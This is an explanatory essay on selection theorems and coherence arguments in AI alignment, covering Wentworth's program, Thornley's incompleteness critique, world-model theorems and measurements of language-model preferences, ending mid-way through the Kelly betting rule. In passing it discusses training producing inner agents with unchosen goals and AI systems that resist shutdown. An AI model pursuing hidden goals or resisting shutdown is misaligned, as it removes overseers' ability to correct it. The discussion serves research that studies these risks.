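# Selection theorems: what has been proved about the structure that training forces on AI systems

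## What a selection theorem claims

A selection theorem is a mathematical result about what a system must be like if some process has selected it for doing well. The process may be biological evolution, market competition, or the training of a neural network. The name comes from John Wentworth's *Selection Theorems* (2021), an essay posted on the web forum LessWrong. Wentworth is an independent researcher on AI alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue what people want of them. Much of that work depends on what goes on inside the systems, and researchers hope to use selection theorems to prove some of this in advance.

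The theory they start from describes an ideal agent, the maximizer of expected utility. This agent has a utility function, which gives every possible outcome a number, and a probability for each outcome given each action. To value an action *a*, it multiplies the utility of each outcome *o* by the outcome's probability and adds up the products:

EU(*a*) = Σ P(*o* | *a*) × U(*o*)

It then takes the action with the highest total. For example, it chooses a sure outcome worth 4 over a 30 percent chance of one worth 10 (and otherwise nothing), because the gamble's total is only 3.

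A neural network is a long calculation containing millions or billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, which start out more or less random. Engineers choose a loss, a score for how badly the network does on some data. Gradient descent computes whether slightly increasing each weight would raise or lower the loss, then shifts all the weights a little in the direction that lowers it. The weights θ become θ − η∇L(θ), where ∇L(θ) is the list of slopes of the loss and η sets the size of the step. Training repeats this step a great many times. In reinforcement learning, the data come from the network's own attempts at a task. A reward scores the results, and the update makes well-rewarded actions more likely. Neither form of training requires the network to hold a utility function or a picture of its surroundings, and whatever structure the network ends up with is a result of gradient descent.

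An outside observer sees only an agent's policy, the rule that maps what the agent has observed, and any goal it is given, to an action. A policy's regret is how far it falls short of the best achievable performance. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) expresses regret as a fraction, δ = 1 − V/V\*, where V is the agent's chance of success and V\* is the highest chance any policy could reach. An agent that succeeds 60 percent of the time where 80 percent is possible has a regret of 1 − 0.6/0.8, or 0.25. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) uses much the same fraction and calls it a failure rate. An agent with low regret can still fail often on a task where even the best policy does.

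Biology and finance led Wentworth to think about the gap between ideal agents and real ones. In AXRP's *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*, a podcast interview from May 2022, he described how the bacterium *E. coli* finds sugar. The cell keeps swimming while the sugar concentration rises. When the concentration falls, the cell stops, tumbles in place and sets off in a random direction. Biologists talk about the cell as if it gathered information and made decisions, but they model it with equations for its chemistry, in which no term represents a goal. Financial markets also puzzled him, because they are very hard to extract money from. By the standard theory, that should make them expected-utility maximizers, but even idealized markets are not.

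He concluded from this that when a real system does well but does not fit the ideal of an agent, the mathematics of the ideal is probably wrong. In his view, the ideal agent is a limiting case that real agents approach, a human more closely than a bacterium and a bacterium more closely than a rock.

### The 2021 proposal

Wentworth's essay opens by asking for the "type signature" of an agent. In programming, a function's type signature is the kind of data it takes in and gives out. "Add 1" and "multiply by 2" do different things, but both turn a number into a number. Wentworth splits an agent's type signature into representation, interfaces and embedding. Representation covers the agent's high-level parts and the data structures that describe them. A goal, for instance, might be a single utility function or a committee of several that must agree. Interfaces are the inputs and outputs that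 connect the parts to one another and to the environment. Embedding is the relation between this abstract description and the physical system that carries it out. Part of this relation is known for *E. coli*, which records whether sugar is increasing through the number of phosphate groups on certain sensor molecules at its surface.

*Understanding Selection Theorems*, a plain-language account from May 2022, illustrates the idea with robots that mop and polish floors. One robot prefers polished floors until it has polished them, and then prefers them bare, so it keeps applying polish and removing it. It also assumes that whatever its camera shows is the room it is in, so if someone holds up a photograph of another room, it tries to clean that room instead. Another robot makes the right decisions but outputs them as English sentences, so it stands beside the mop repeating "pick up mop". A builder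 who keeps the robots that clean well and scraps the rest will, without intending to, select for particular type signatures.

Wentworth defines a selection theorem as a theorem about which type signatures a selection process will favor in some broad class of environments. He notes that organisms that never move, such as plants, do not usually develop brains, and suggests that this observation might one day be generalized into a selection theorem about agents.

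By Wentworth's definition, a selection theorem "need not directly talk about selection". It can describe a property of the best systems, or of most of the good ones, and leave the reader to add that selection tends to find them. His leading example is the coherence theorems, which show that a strategy that does not amount to maximizing expected utility loses out to some other available strategy. The proof does not involve evolution or training. Other results deal more directly with the selection process. Wentworth readily accepted as a selection theorem a paper offered by Linda Linsefors about how certain learning algorithms behave in environments that respond to both their actions and the probabilities of those actions.

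The looseness is useful because it lets the program use decades of existing mathematics. But many of the theorems assume, as a separate premise, that selection will find the optimum, and someone has to defend that premise for each kind of selection.

Wentworth expected progress to be piecemeal at first. Each theorem would settle one aspect of agents, and several together would narrow down the possibilities. He hoped most of the core ideas would eventually merge into a few "Fundamental Theorems of Agency", perhaps even one, though he did not think the program's usefulness depended on that.

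He had two main uses in mind. The more important was understanding human values. Evolution selected humans, so a theorem about what evolved goals look like would supply assumptions that people now have to guess when they try to infer human values from behaviour or brains. He told a commenter that researchers do not yet understand what kind of thing they are trying to align AI with. The other use concerned unintended inner agents. Training might produce a network containing a process that pursues a goal nobody chose. With a good theorem, researchers would know when to expect such a process and what to look for in the weights.

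That second use needs theorems about internal organization, and Wentworth's *What Selection Theorems Do We Expect/Want?* (2021) asks mostly for these. It starts from Scott Garrabrant's formula (A → B) → A, where A stands for actions and B for outcomes. A → B is a model that predicts what each action leads to, and the whole agent is a function that takes in this model and returns an action. Wentworth wanted to know whether evolved agents have this form inside, with separate modules for the world model, the goals and the search for a good action. He thought that large systems in sufficiently complex environments would. He also expected evolved agents to have goals about natural abstractions, which are summaries of the world, such as the temperature of a gas, that almost any observer would find useful.

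He thought that to get there he would mainly need to study optima that are broad and robust, not just optimal performance. An optimum is broad if small changes to the system's parameters do little harm. Evolution and gradient descent both move in small steps, so they will probably never reach a superb design if all its near neighbours fail. An optimum is robust if small changes to the environment do little harm. Real selection uses a limited sample of situations, which should favour systems that do not depend on the sample's details.

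Wentworth also used robustness to argue that training favors inner agents. A choice fixed during training has to suit every environment the system might meet, while a choice made as the system runs can depend on what it has just observed. The more the environments differ, the more a system gains by doing some of its own searching. He presented this as an informal argument that still needed a proof.

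### What came of the program

In the comments under the original essay, Victoria Krakovna, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, called the proposal one of the most useful directions in the foundations of alignment because it applies directly to machine learning. She valued it as a rigorous way to think about inductive bias, which is whatever makes a training process produce one solution rather than others that score equally well. In January 2023, a reviewer posting as DragonGod compared selection theorems to the theory of algorithms. Any method that sorts a list of *n* items by comparing pairs needs at least roughly *n* log *n* comparisons in the worst case, whatever computer it runs on, and DragonGod hoped for safety guarantees that would likewise hold when AI designs change. DragonGod also doubted that "agent" was the right category for systems such as language models.

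Rohin Shah, who wrote the *Alignment Newsletter*, was more reserved. He thought the program might plausibly improve our understanding of agency, and so give some idea of how AI systems will behave or how to infer human values. But he did not expect any theorem to derive a catastrophe from the assumption of intelligence alone, and he was more excited about studying particular routes to advanced AI. About two years after the proposal, Thomas Kwa, another alignment researcher, still found the essay valuable but had seen little research into selection theorems since. Kwa suggested that the problem was perhaps too hard for the field at the time.

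Researchers did prove new theorems, though, and these concern world models. In 2024 Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt of Google DeepMind proved that an agent able to adapt well to many changes in its environment must have learned the environment's causal structure. In 2025 Richens and colleagues proved a related result for agents that can pursue many different goals. Nayebi explicitly uses Wentworth's term and extends the results to agents that choose partly at random, do well only on average, or cannot observe everything that matters.

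Wentworth's work has meanwhile moved to natural abstraction. *The Plan* (2025), his yearly account of his research, lists among its open problems the search for laws of how patterns in the world get "burned in" to trained or evolved systems, an area he describes as wide open. He had wanted selection theorems to supply something very close to this.

### How much a theorem can conclude

Researchers disagree about whether the new results deliver what the program was after. A *summary of robust agents learn causal world model*, written during a fellowship in the theory of agency, calls the 2024 theorem a real advance but objects to the words "world model" in the paper's title. On this view, a world model is a distinct part of a system that stands in for the world and that the rest of the system uses. The theorem instead shows that an outsider who asks the agent the right questions can reconstruct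 the causal structure from its answers. It leaves open whether the agent ever uses such a reconstruction.

The objection is right and applies well beyond that paper. Conclusions about selected systems come in three strengths, and it is easy to claim a conclusion of a different strength from the one proved.

An *as-if conclusion* is a claim that a system's behaviour can be described in a certain way, whatever happens inside the system. For example, a thermostat that switches a heater on below 20 degrees and off above 20 behaves as if it were maximizing a utility function that peaks at 20. The mechanism inside may be only a strip of metal that bends with the heat, but the description is enough for someone who only wants to predict when the heater will come on.

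An *informational conclusion* is that certain facts can be recovered from the system's policy or memory. For example, a delivery robot might run on a lookup table in which each row lists a room, a destination and the correct door to take. The table contains no floor plan and the robot never plans a route. But someone who has never seen the building could work out what lies beyond each door in a room from the destinations listed with it. In this sense, the table determines the building's layout. Richens and colleagues write that learning a sufficiently capable policy is "informationally equivalent" to learning a world model, and their proof supports the claim in this same sense.

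A *structural conclusion* is about a system's internal organization. Suppose a second robot stores a floor plan in one component and uses another to search the plan for a route. It may always take the same doors as the first robot, in which case we can tell them apart only by looking inside them. If we mark one door as locked in the floor plan, the second robot changes its route to every destination behind that door. If we change one row of the first robot's table, its behavior changes only in that one case.

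Wentworth's hope of finding inner agents by examining a network's weights depends on structural conclusions, because a proof that facts are recoverable doesn't show where in the weights to look for them.

### From a theorem to a trained network

Anyone who wants to apply a selection theorem to an actual network has four things to find out.

In most selection theorems, the process selects for low regret, but the range of tasks matters as much as the score. Richens and colleagues prove that a policy that is perfect only at goals for the very next step need not reveal anything about how the environment works. Their proof that a policy does reveal this requires goals that take several steps. As Nayebi remarks, no theorem can prove that an agent must distinguish between situations if its goals never test the difference.

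*What form of agent does the theorem assume?* Every selection theorem assumes part of the type signature and derives another part, and the assumed part is often unstated. Coherence theorems assume an agent that faces something like bets. The 2024 theorem treats the agent as a function that receives a description of each change in its environment and returns a policy. Real agents, however, have to notice changes through their senses, according to the *summary* of that paper. A theorem may also assume that the agent accepts goals as an input, in which case it cannot explain why a system would come to have goals.

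*What does the theorem derive?* The three strengths classify the possible answers. The wording of a title or abstract is a poor guide to the answer, so it is safer to read the last line of the proof.

*What links the optimum to the output of training?* Many theorems describe the best possible system, or one that no other system can beat. Gradient descent may not find such a system, because it uses only information about networks close to the current one. A comment under *The Plan* gives a rough estimate, neither rigorously derived nor tested, of how much this matters. Suppose a solution has 1,000 pieces that are useless until all of them are in place. A local method can then do no better than wander until it finds the whole arrangement by luck, which takes on the order of *e* to the power 1,000*c* steps, for some constant *c*. If the pieces come in groups that each improve performance a little,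 and the largest group has 50 pieces, the number of steps drops to about *e* to the power 50*c*. Training can therefore find one solution and never find another that scores equally well.

Theorems that assume only low regret partly avoid this difficulty. Regret is a property of the finished policy, so in principle one can check the premise by testing the network on the relevant tasks, without knowing how it was trained. Applying a theorem about optimal or unbeatable strategies instead requires showing that the pressure on the system was strong enough, and of the right kind, to remove every strategy that another could beat.

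## Utility functions from avoiding dominated choices

The coherence theorems, Wentworth's leading example, are a group of older results from economics and statistics. Arbital's *Coherence theorems*, an encyclopedia entry by the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, says roughly that an agent whose behaviour does not fit any consistent ranking of outcomes must be following a dominated strategy. A strategy is dominated if another available strategy is better in some respect the agent cares about and no worse in any other. In an example the entry borrows from the computer scientist Steve Omohundro, someone who prefers San Francisco to San Jose, Oakland to San Francisco, and San Jose to Oakland will waste a lot of money on taxis. A series of trades that drains an agent's money in this way is called a money pump.

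The need to avoid dominated choices is a good argument against circular preferences. Deriving a full utility function takes much more, and the famous theorems prove less of what is needed than people often assume.

### The four theorems

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theorem is about choices between lotteries. A lottery is a list of outcomes with a known probability for each, and the theorem puts four conditions on an agent's preferences:

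- Completeness: of any two lotteries, the agent finds at least one to be at least as good as the other.
- Transitivity: if X is at least as good as Y, and Y at least as good as Z, then X is at least as good as Z.
- Independence: if the agent prefers X to Y, it also prefers a gamble that gives X with probability *p* and Z otherwise to a gamble that gives Y with probability *p* and Z otherwise.
- Continuity: if the agent prefers X to Y and Y to Z, then a gamble between X and Z beats Y when the odds of X are good enough, and loses to Y when they are bad enough.

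An agent's preferences meet all four conditions if and only if there is a utility function whose expected value ranks lotteries exactly as the agent does. The proof builds this function from the agent's own choices and involves no trade, loss or competitor. For any outcome between the best and the worst, there is some probability *p* at which the agent is indifferent between getting that outcome for sure and taking a gamble that gives the best outcome with probability *p* and the worst otherwise. This *p* is the outcome's utility. By independence, the agent is indifferent between a lottery and the same lottery with each outcome replaced by its matching gamble, so every lottery is equivalent to a single chance of getting the best outcome. That chance is the lottery's expected utility, and the agent prefers a bigger chance to a smaller one.

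Leonard Savage's theorem derives probabilities instead of taking them as given. It starts from preferences among acts whose results depend on facts the agent doesn't know. If these preferences satisfy a longer list of conditions, including completeness and transitivity, we can derive both a utility for each outcome and a probability for each event. The theorem doesn't involve dominated strategies either, but it is a possible way to infer an agent's world model from its choices.

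The Dutch book theorems restrict an agent's beliefs but not its preferences. Suppose someone is 60 percent confident that it will rain and also 60 percent confident that it won't. They will pay 60 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if it rains and another 60 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if it doesn't, spending $1.20 in total to collect exactly $1. An agent is open to a guaranteed loss like this exactly when its degrees of belief break the laws of probability. A companion theorem shows that agents are also open to a guaranteed loss if they update their beliefs by anything other than the standard rule for conditional probability.

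The complete class theorem comes closest to what a selection argument needs. It applies to an agent that doesn't know which of several circumstances it is in. Suppose that taking an umbrella scores 10 if it rains and 0 if it's dry, leaving it at home scores 0 and 10, and wearing a poncho scores 4 either way. Neither of the first two policies dominates the poncho, but tossing a coin to choose between them does, because it averages 5 in either weather. An expected-utility maximizer would also never choose the poncho, because one of the other two policies averages at least 5 whatever the chance of rain. In general, the theorem shows that with finitely many circumstances and policies, and randomizing allowed, a policy is undominated if and only if it maximizes expected utility for some probability distribution that gives every circumstance a positive chance.

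To see why, plot each policy as a point whose coordinates are its scores in the different circumstances. Randomizing between policies fills in the space between the points. An undominated policy lies on the upper edge of the resulting shape, where a straight line can touch the shape without cutting through it. The line's slope gives each circumstance a relative weight, and scaling these weights to add up to 1 gives the probabilities. The theorem derives only the probabilities. It takes the scores as given, since it assumes an agent that already has complete and transitive preferences over results.

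### The selection argument and its missing step

The argument from selection to utility functions has two premises and a conclusion:

1. An agent that does not act as if maximizing expected utility is liable to follow a dominated strategy.
2. Strong selection removes systems that follow dominated strategies.
3. So the systems that survive strong selection act as if maximizing expected utility.

Bales explains in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation* that a version of this argument supports a prediction about AI systems far more capable than today's, without requiring any knowledge of how they will be built. Even if the argument works, it shows only that these systems will act as if they were maximizing a utility function.

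The philosopher Elliott Thornley disputed premise 1 in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023). Thornley reviewed the results cited for the premise and found that none of them states it. The von Neumann–Morgenstern and Savage theorems don't mention dominated strategies, the Dutch book theorems don't constrain preferences, and the complete class theorem assumes completeness instead of deriving it. Completeness is the most important condition because an agent with incomplete preferences has no utility function that represents them.

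Completeness requires that an agent choosing between X and Y prefers X, prefers Y, or is indifferent. An agent that must choose can still violate it, because there are two ways to lack a preference. The first is indifference, which disappears when one option improves slightly. Someone offered two pots of ten dollars each is indifferent between them, but will prefer either pot if a dollar is added to it. The second is what Thornley calls a preferential gap, which can survive a slight improvement. Someone choosing between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album may have no preference, and may still have none after a dollar is added to the egg.

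Let A be the egg, A− the egg minus a dollar, and B the album. The agent prefers A to A− but has a gap between A and B and another between B and A−. It faces two decisions and knows about both in advance. It can first take A and stop, or move on and choose between B and A−. Moving on doesn't violate its preferences, because it doesn't prefer A to B. Neither does then choosing A−, because it doesn't prefer B to A−. An agent that does both ends up with A− when it could have had A, so it has followed a dominated strategy.

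This pump is weaker than the one with the taxis, where circular preferences lead the agent to make every losing trade. Here the agent's preferences only permit the loss, and the agent can avoid it by never choosing an option it likes less than one it has already turned down. After passing up A, the agent refuses A− and takes B.

Thornley also shows that the policy never forces an agent to act against its preferences, provided the agent has transitive strict preferences and can foresee the offers and its own later choices. Such an agent moves on only if something ahead is not worse than what it is giving up. Suppose it gave up A, and the policy then ruled out B for being worse than A, leaving only an option C that the agent likes less than B. By transitivity, C would also be worse than A. Everything ahead would then have been worse than A, so the agent would not have moved on.

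The policy requires memory, which matters for trained systems. Whether the agent may take A− over B depends on whether it has already turned down A. If it considers only the current options and chooses at random when there is a preferential gap between them, it will sometimes be money-pumped, ending up with A− after turning down A.

Johan Gustafsson has published money-pump arguments for all four von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions. But as Thornley points out, the arguments for transitivity, independence and continuity assume that the agent's preferences are complete. If selection doesn't force completeness, these arguments don't show that selected agents satisfy the other three conditions.

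One reply is that Thornley's title depends on a narrow definition. A commenter under *There are no coherence theorems* preferred a looser one, on which a coherence theorem shows that an agent that avoids some kind of self-defeating behaviour has some kind of consistency. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem surely meets this definition. Thornley answered that however the behaviour and the consistency are specified, either no such theorem exists or the theorem doesn't support the argument about advanced AI. The commenter is right that the theorems are real and deserve a name, but Thornley is right about the argument, which needs premise 1 itself rather than something similar.

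### Committees

Wentworth had reached a similar view of incomplete preferences some years earlier. *Why Subagents?* (2019) describes an agent that prefers pizza with either pepperoni or mushroom to plain cheese, and both toppings together to either one alone, but won't trade pepperoni alone for mushroom alone or the reverse. No ordinary utility function can represent these preferences, but a committee of two can, with one member who cares only about pepperoni and another who cares only about mushrooms. The agent accepts a trade only if neither member loses by it. If we write the members' utilities as a pair, cheese is (0, 0), pepperoni (1, 0), mushroom (0, 1) and both toppings (1, 1). Going from pepperoni to mushroom lowers the first member's utility from 1 to 0, so that member vetoes the trade.

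Wentworth showed that any preferences without cycles over a finite set of options match those of some committee of this kind. The proof places the options in a space with enough dimensions that one option is preferred to another exactly when it is at least as high along every dimension. Each dimension is one member's utility, and the smallest number of dimensions that works is called the order dimension.

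He thought that such preferences arise naturally in systems with internal state. Suppose a traveller in New York wants to stay there after coming from Washington but wants to go on to Boston after coming from Philadelphia. From outside, the traveller seems to have changed preferences for no reason. We can remove this apparent inconsistency by splitting New York into two states, one for each route. But the traveller can never trade one of these states for the other, so there is no preference between them. Similarly, the distribution of wealth among traders in a financial market affects what the market will buy, and the traders will never agree to change that distribution. This was how Wentworth explained why markets are hard to exploit even though they don't maximize a utility function.

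The proof covers only choices without uncertainty. Wentworth conjectured that with uncertainty, an undominated system would behave like a committee whose members each have probabilities as well as utilities, but he had not started on a proof and called the problem wide open. The committee also describes only the system's behaviour. A system may have gaps in its preferences because it lacks information or computing time, without containing anything that resembles a committee member.

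In 2023 Wentworth changed his mind. Nate Soares, another alignment researcher, had persuaded him that the members would do better by making a deal, and he and David Lorell set out the argument in *Why Not Subagents?* (2023). They imagine choosing a pizza together, with these utilities:

| | Sausage | Pepperoni | Anchovy | Mushroom | Cheese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| John | 4 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| David | 4 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

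John and David both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but they disagree about how anchovy compares with either. This is Thornley's example again, with pepperoni as A, mushroom as A− and anchovy as B. They receive random offers to swap their current pizza for another. John vetoes any swap from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes any swap from anchovy to pepperoni, so they can get stuck with mushroom.

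Before the offers begin, they sign a contract in which each gives up one of these vetoes with some probability. They choose the probabilities so that anchovy remains exactly as likely as before. For example, the contract might change their chances of getting mushroom, anchovy and pepperoni from 30, 40 and 30 percent to 20, 40 and 40 percent. Because both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, John's expected utility rises from 1.9 to 2.0 and David's from 2.1 to 2.2.

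The general claim is that an agent can always gain like this if it prefers one option to another and has a gap between each of them and a third option. If no three options fit this pattern, a utility function already describes the agent's preferences, so only utility maximizers have no reason to change. This mattered to Wentworth and Lorell because Thornley had proposed using incomplete preferences to build AI systems that don't resist being shut down. If such systems would trade their gaps away, the proposal may not work.

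Wentworth and Lorell present this as an intuitive argument and list several gaps in it. The two parties to the contract plan for the future when they sign it but ignore the future when they trade. In a more realistic market, they might accept a mushroom pizza to swap it later for sausage, so the value of each pizza would change with time and new information. They might also disagree about which offers are likely, so there may be no single contract that suits both.

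The two arguments also differ in what they assume the agents know. Thornley's agent knows every offer in advance, so its policy can protect it from a loss. John and David don't know what offers will come, and the contract gives them an expected gain that they would otherwise miss. An agent can avoid every sure loss and still miss expected gains, so whether selection removes gaps depends on whether it rewards those gains and whether anything in the process can do what the contract does. Wentworth and Lorell suggest that evolution or gradient descent might do this by adjusting the preferences in advance.

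### What the utilities are about

Rohin Shah raised a different objection, which applies even to agents with complete preferences. If utilities can depend on whole histories of the world, every behaviour maximizes some utility function, so learning that an AI system maximizes expected utility tells us nothing about what it will do. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, restates the objection using a creature that just twitches on the ground. The creature maximizes expected utility if its utility function assigns 1 to doing exactly what it does after every possible history and 0 to anything else. Similarly, someone who pays to fly to Paris and pays again to fly home hasn't fallen for a money pump if they wanted a trip to Paris.

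To make any predictions, we have to assume something about what the agent wants. For example, we might assume that it wants some resource, such as money or energy, only as a means to other things. Then a series of choices that returns the agent to where it started, but with less of the resource, is a waste.

Wentworth's *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* (2024) makes an assumption of this type explicit. The agent moves through a series of states, each action has one certain result, and only the final state has any value. For example, a robot can move from any room to any other at each step but always stays where it is. If it starts in the kitchen, it ends there, so staying is optimal only if the kitchen is at least as good as every other room. The same is true for every other starting room, so the robot's policy is optimal only if all the rooms are equally good, in which case every policy is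 optimal.

The general proof works backwards from the end. The value of a state at time *t* is the highest value among the states the agent can reach next:

V(*s*, *t*) = max V(*s*′, *t* + 1)

An optimal policy always moves to a next state with this highest value. Suppose that at the same time step, a policy picks state X over state Y from one position and Y over X from another. For the policy to be optimal, each must be worth at least as much as the other, so X and Y have equal value. The final states that the policy reaches from X and Y must then also have equal value. If a chain of such equalities links all the final states, the policy is optimal only when they all have the same value. Wentworth also proves that any policy without such a chain is optimal for some set of final-state values that are not all equal.

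The theorem doesn't need trades or an adversary. It extends to policies that are only nearly optimal, for which an inconsistent choice means that two values are close rather than equal. But it assumes no rewards along the way. Wentworth notes that if the earlier steps can carry any reward, every policy is optimal for some set of rewards, which is also Shah's point. The theorem also leaves out uncertainty, and Wentworth says that the proof fails if the agent cannot see which state it is in.

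The theorem also doesn't fill the gap in premise 1. An agent that keeps whatever it has when its options are A and B, or B and A−, makes inconsistent choices in the theorem's sense, so it is not maximizing any interesting value over final states. Thornley already accepts this. The theorem does not show that such an agent ends up with something it likes less than what it could have had. A commenter under *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* also objected that people move from the modest claim that one can represent a system as a utility maximizer to the alarming claim that it works like one inside, which still needs an argument.

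Grace thinks that Shah's objection proves less than people think. Coherence may not rule out any behaviour, but it can still make some behaviours more likely. If the parts of an agent that produce its behaviour conflict, there is pressure to change them even when the behaviour looks fine from outside. She compares two couples sitting in parked cars. One couple is happy to sit there, while the other is parked because they can't agree whether to go to the mountains or the sea. The two cars look the same to an observer, but only the second is likely to drive off once the argument is over.

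Grace thinks the pressure can come from the agent revising itself, from whatever process produces the agent, or from competition with more coherent agents. She expects the resulting agent to be much like the original but less wasteful. For instance, an agent that values a red ball at anywhere from ten to fifteen blue ones will probably settle on about twelve, and is unlikely to start caring about a particular sequence of red and blue balls. That seems plausible, though she worked through only the case of self-revision and assumed that selection would be similar. She also acknowledges that the pressure can't be very strong, since humans are still inconsistent after hundreds of thousands of years.

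### Does training punish dominated trades?

Premise 2 requires the training signal to penalize dominated choices. Language models go through several kinds of training, and whether the premise holds depends on the kind.

In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next piece of a text, mostly text written by people. This task involves no trades, and if a writer's preferences are cyclic, the model scores best by predicting the cycle. Later, developers often train the model on human judgments of its answers, using a numerical score for each answer. Because the scores are numbers, any two answers can be compared and the ranking cannot contain a cycle. But training grades one conversation at a time, so if a model prefers X to Y in one conversation, Y to Z in another and Z to X in a third, training never penalizes the combination.

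Reinforcement learning on longer tasks is closer to what the argument needs, but it penalizes a dominated choice only when that choice lowers the reward. Suppose a model must repair a program within a limited number of steps, and its reward depends on whether the program passes its tests. Undoing and redoing the same change uses up steps, so training will tend to remove this habit if it makes the model run out. If the limit is generous, the model can repeat the cycle several times and still get the full reward.

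For the same reason, training puts pressure only on outcomes that the reward distinguishes, such as passed tests or points in a game. It may produce a system that is very consistent about finishing programs but has no settled ranking of anything else. Such a system can also avoid dominated choices in the way Thornley describes, because a language model can look back at the options it has turned down within a single task.

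So we can reasonably expect some coherence in trained systems, but only about what they were trained on. On other matters, *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) rightly cautions that researchers have to test whether a language model's probabilities reflect stable preferences, because its design guarantees only that each possible answer has a probability.

### Measurements in language models

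In the best-known test, *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika, Yin and colleagues wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, ranging from "You receive a kayak" to an asteroid devastating the Earth. They asked 23 language models which of two outcomes they would prefer, and the models had to answer "A" or "B". They asked each question repeatedly, with the outcomes in both orders, which gave them a probability for each choice.

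They then fitted a statistical model in which each outcome *x* has a utility that varies randomly around an average μ(*x*) with variance σ²(*x*). The predicted chance of choosing *x* over *y* is

P(*x* over *y*) = Φ( (μ(*x*) − μ(*y*)) / √(σ²(*x*) + σ²(*y*)) )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the averages are 1 apart and the two variances add up to 1, for example, the model should choose *x* about 84 percent of the time.

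The fit improved steadily as language models got larger. In the largest ones, fewer than 1 percent of sampled triples of outcomes formed a cycle, compared with the 25 percent that random answers would produce. Larger models also valued lotteries closer to their expected utility. When the researchers asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named their own highest-utility option more than 60 percent of the time. The fitted rankings were similar when the researchers translated the questions into other languages, reworded them, relabelled the options or placed them in long software logs. Some of the preferences were disturbing, and GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life.

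These results are strong evidence of consistency but weak evidence of completeness. Mazeika and colleagues use decisiveness as a stand-in for completeness, but a model that must answer "A" or "B" cannot express a preferential gap. An even split between the answers could mean either indifference or a gap. Thornley's test would distinguish the two by improving one option slightly and checking whether the split changes.

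Avoiding dominated trades also probably doesn't explain the consistency, since nobody trains language models to trade goods such as kayaks against policies such as carbon taxes. Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models have similar utilities, and suspect that this is because their training text overlaps. They also trained simple linear readouts that predict the utilities from a model's internal activity. This is evidence that the network contains information about the utilities, but it doesn't show that the network uses them to choose.

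Whether there is really a single ranking is now in dispute. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, tested seven models whose weights are public. They asked about every pair among 50 items in each of four sets: city populations, the half-lives of isotopes, jokes, and people whom a runaway car might hit. They looked for violations of a condition called strong stochastic transitivity. If a model chooses *i* over *j* and *j* over *k* at least half the time, it should choose *i* over *k* at least as often as the larger of those two rates:

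P(*i* over *k*) ≥ max( P(*i* over *j*), P(*j* over *k*) )

Any single ranking with the same kind of random noise on every item satisfies this condition. The models violated it more than such noise could explain, even when the wording and order of the options were held fixed. For instance, OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly preferred sacrificing the old woman to sacrificing the athlete.

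This contradicts the earlier study less directly than it seems to. The condition is stricter than the absence of cycles, because rates of 90, 90 and 80 percent break it without forming one. The formula in *Utility Engineering* also gives each outcome its own amount of noise, and a single ranking with unequal noise can break the condition too. But a single ranking with equal or unequal noise can't produce a true cycle like the one with the athlete. That cycle fails even the weaker standard in *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026), which sets out to test choices among seven moral principles. The standard requires only that a model's choices agree with one fixed order at least half the time on every pair.

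Chawla and colleagues propose that a model contains several consistent rankings and draws one at random for each answer. Their account often predicted new choices better than a single ranking did. The number of rankings required varied a lot by model and topic. Fitting the answers of Google's Gemma 4 31B took only one ranking for the runaway car and about three for jokes. For the runaway car, DeepSeek-R1 14B's answers took nearly five, although the method becomes unreliable at about that number.

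The 2026 proposal resembles Wentworth's committee, but the two behave differently. Each member of his committee can veto any trade, so the committee's trades never form a cycle. Under the 2026 proposal, whichever ranking comes up decides the trade alone, and a different one may decide the next. Someone could money-pump such a system, so the finding doesn't support the idea that selection has made these models undominated.

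What a test measures depends heavily on what researchers ask the model to do. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) instructs the model to maximize money in its tests of independence and continuity, so a good score shows that the model can follow a given goal, not that training gave it one. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) has models assign numbers to the preferences of a person described to them, and finds that their answers are inconsistent with one another.

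Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested most directly whether the rankings matter outside the questionnaire. They first replicated the basic finding in seven newer models. Across four kinds of outcome for each model, the fitted rankings predicted an average of 94.4 percent of held-out choices, and never less than 88.9 percent. They then gave the models writing tasks, including essays, grant abstracts and translations, and told them that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if their entry won a competition. The model had ranked some of these outcomes high and others low. Other language models judged the entries without knowing whether the outcome at stake was one the model had ranked high or low.

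Across 8,400 pairs, the entry written for the preferred outcome won 51.2 percent of the time when there was a winner, which is indistinguishable from chance. None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable effect. The models could have written better, since urging them to make an effort improved the work in 25 of the 28. The imaginary sponsor's plans did have some effect on the writing. When the sponsor promised to fund something harmful, the models' entries won only 40.5 percent of the time against entries written with no sponsor. A utility function predicts these models' answers to questions about preferences very well, but the models did not work detectably harder for the outcomes they said they preferred.

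## Betting markets and the Kelly rule

The coherence theorems don't specify the process that removes dominated strategies. In repeated betting, the mathematics includes that process, because a bettor who does badly has less money for later bets. The growth of wealth is the selection process, and we can calculate who ends up with the money.

### The rule for a repeated bet

Kelly (1956), in *A New Interpretation of Information Rate*, imagined a gambler who hears the results of baseball games over an unreliable wire while bets are still open. The bets pay even odds, so a winning stake earns its own value again. Each tip is right with probability *q* and wrong with probability *p* = 1 − *q*. If the gambler always stakes a fraction *f* of current wealth, then after *W* wins and *L* losses a starting sum V₀ has become

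V = V₀ × (1 + *f*)^*W* × (1 − *f*)^*L*

The order of the wins and losses makes no difference. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, and over many bets the share of wins settles at *q*. The average growth in log wealth per bet is therefore

G(*f*) = *q* log(1 + *f*) + *p* log(1 − *f*)

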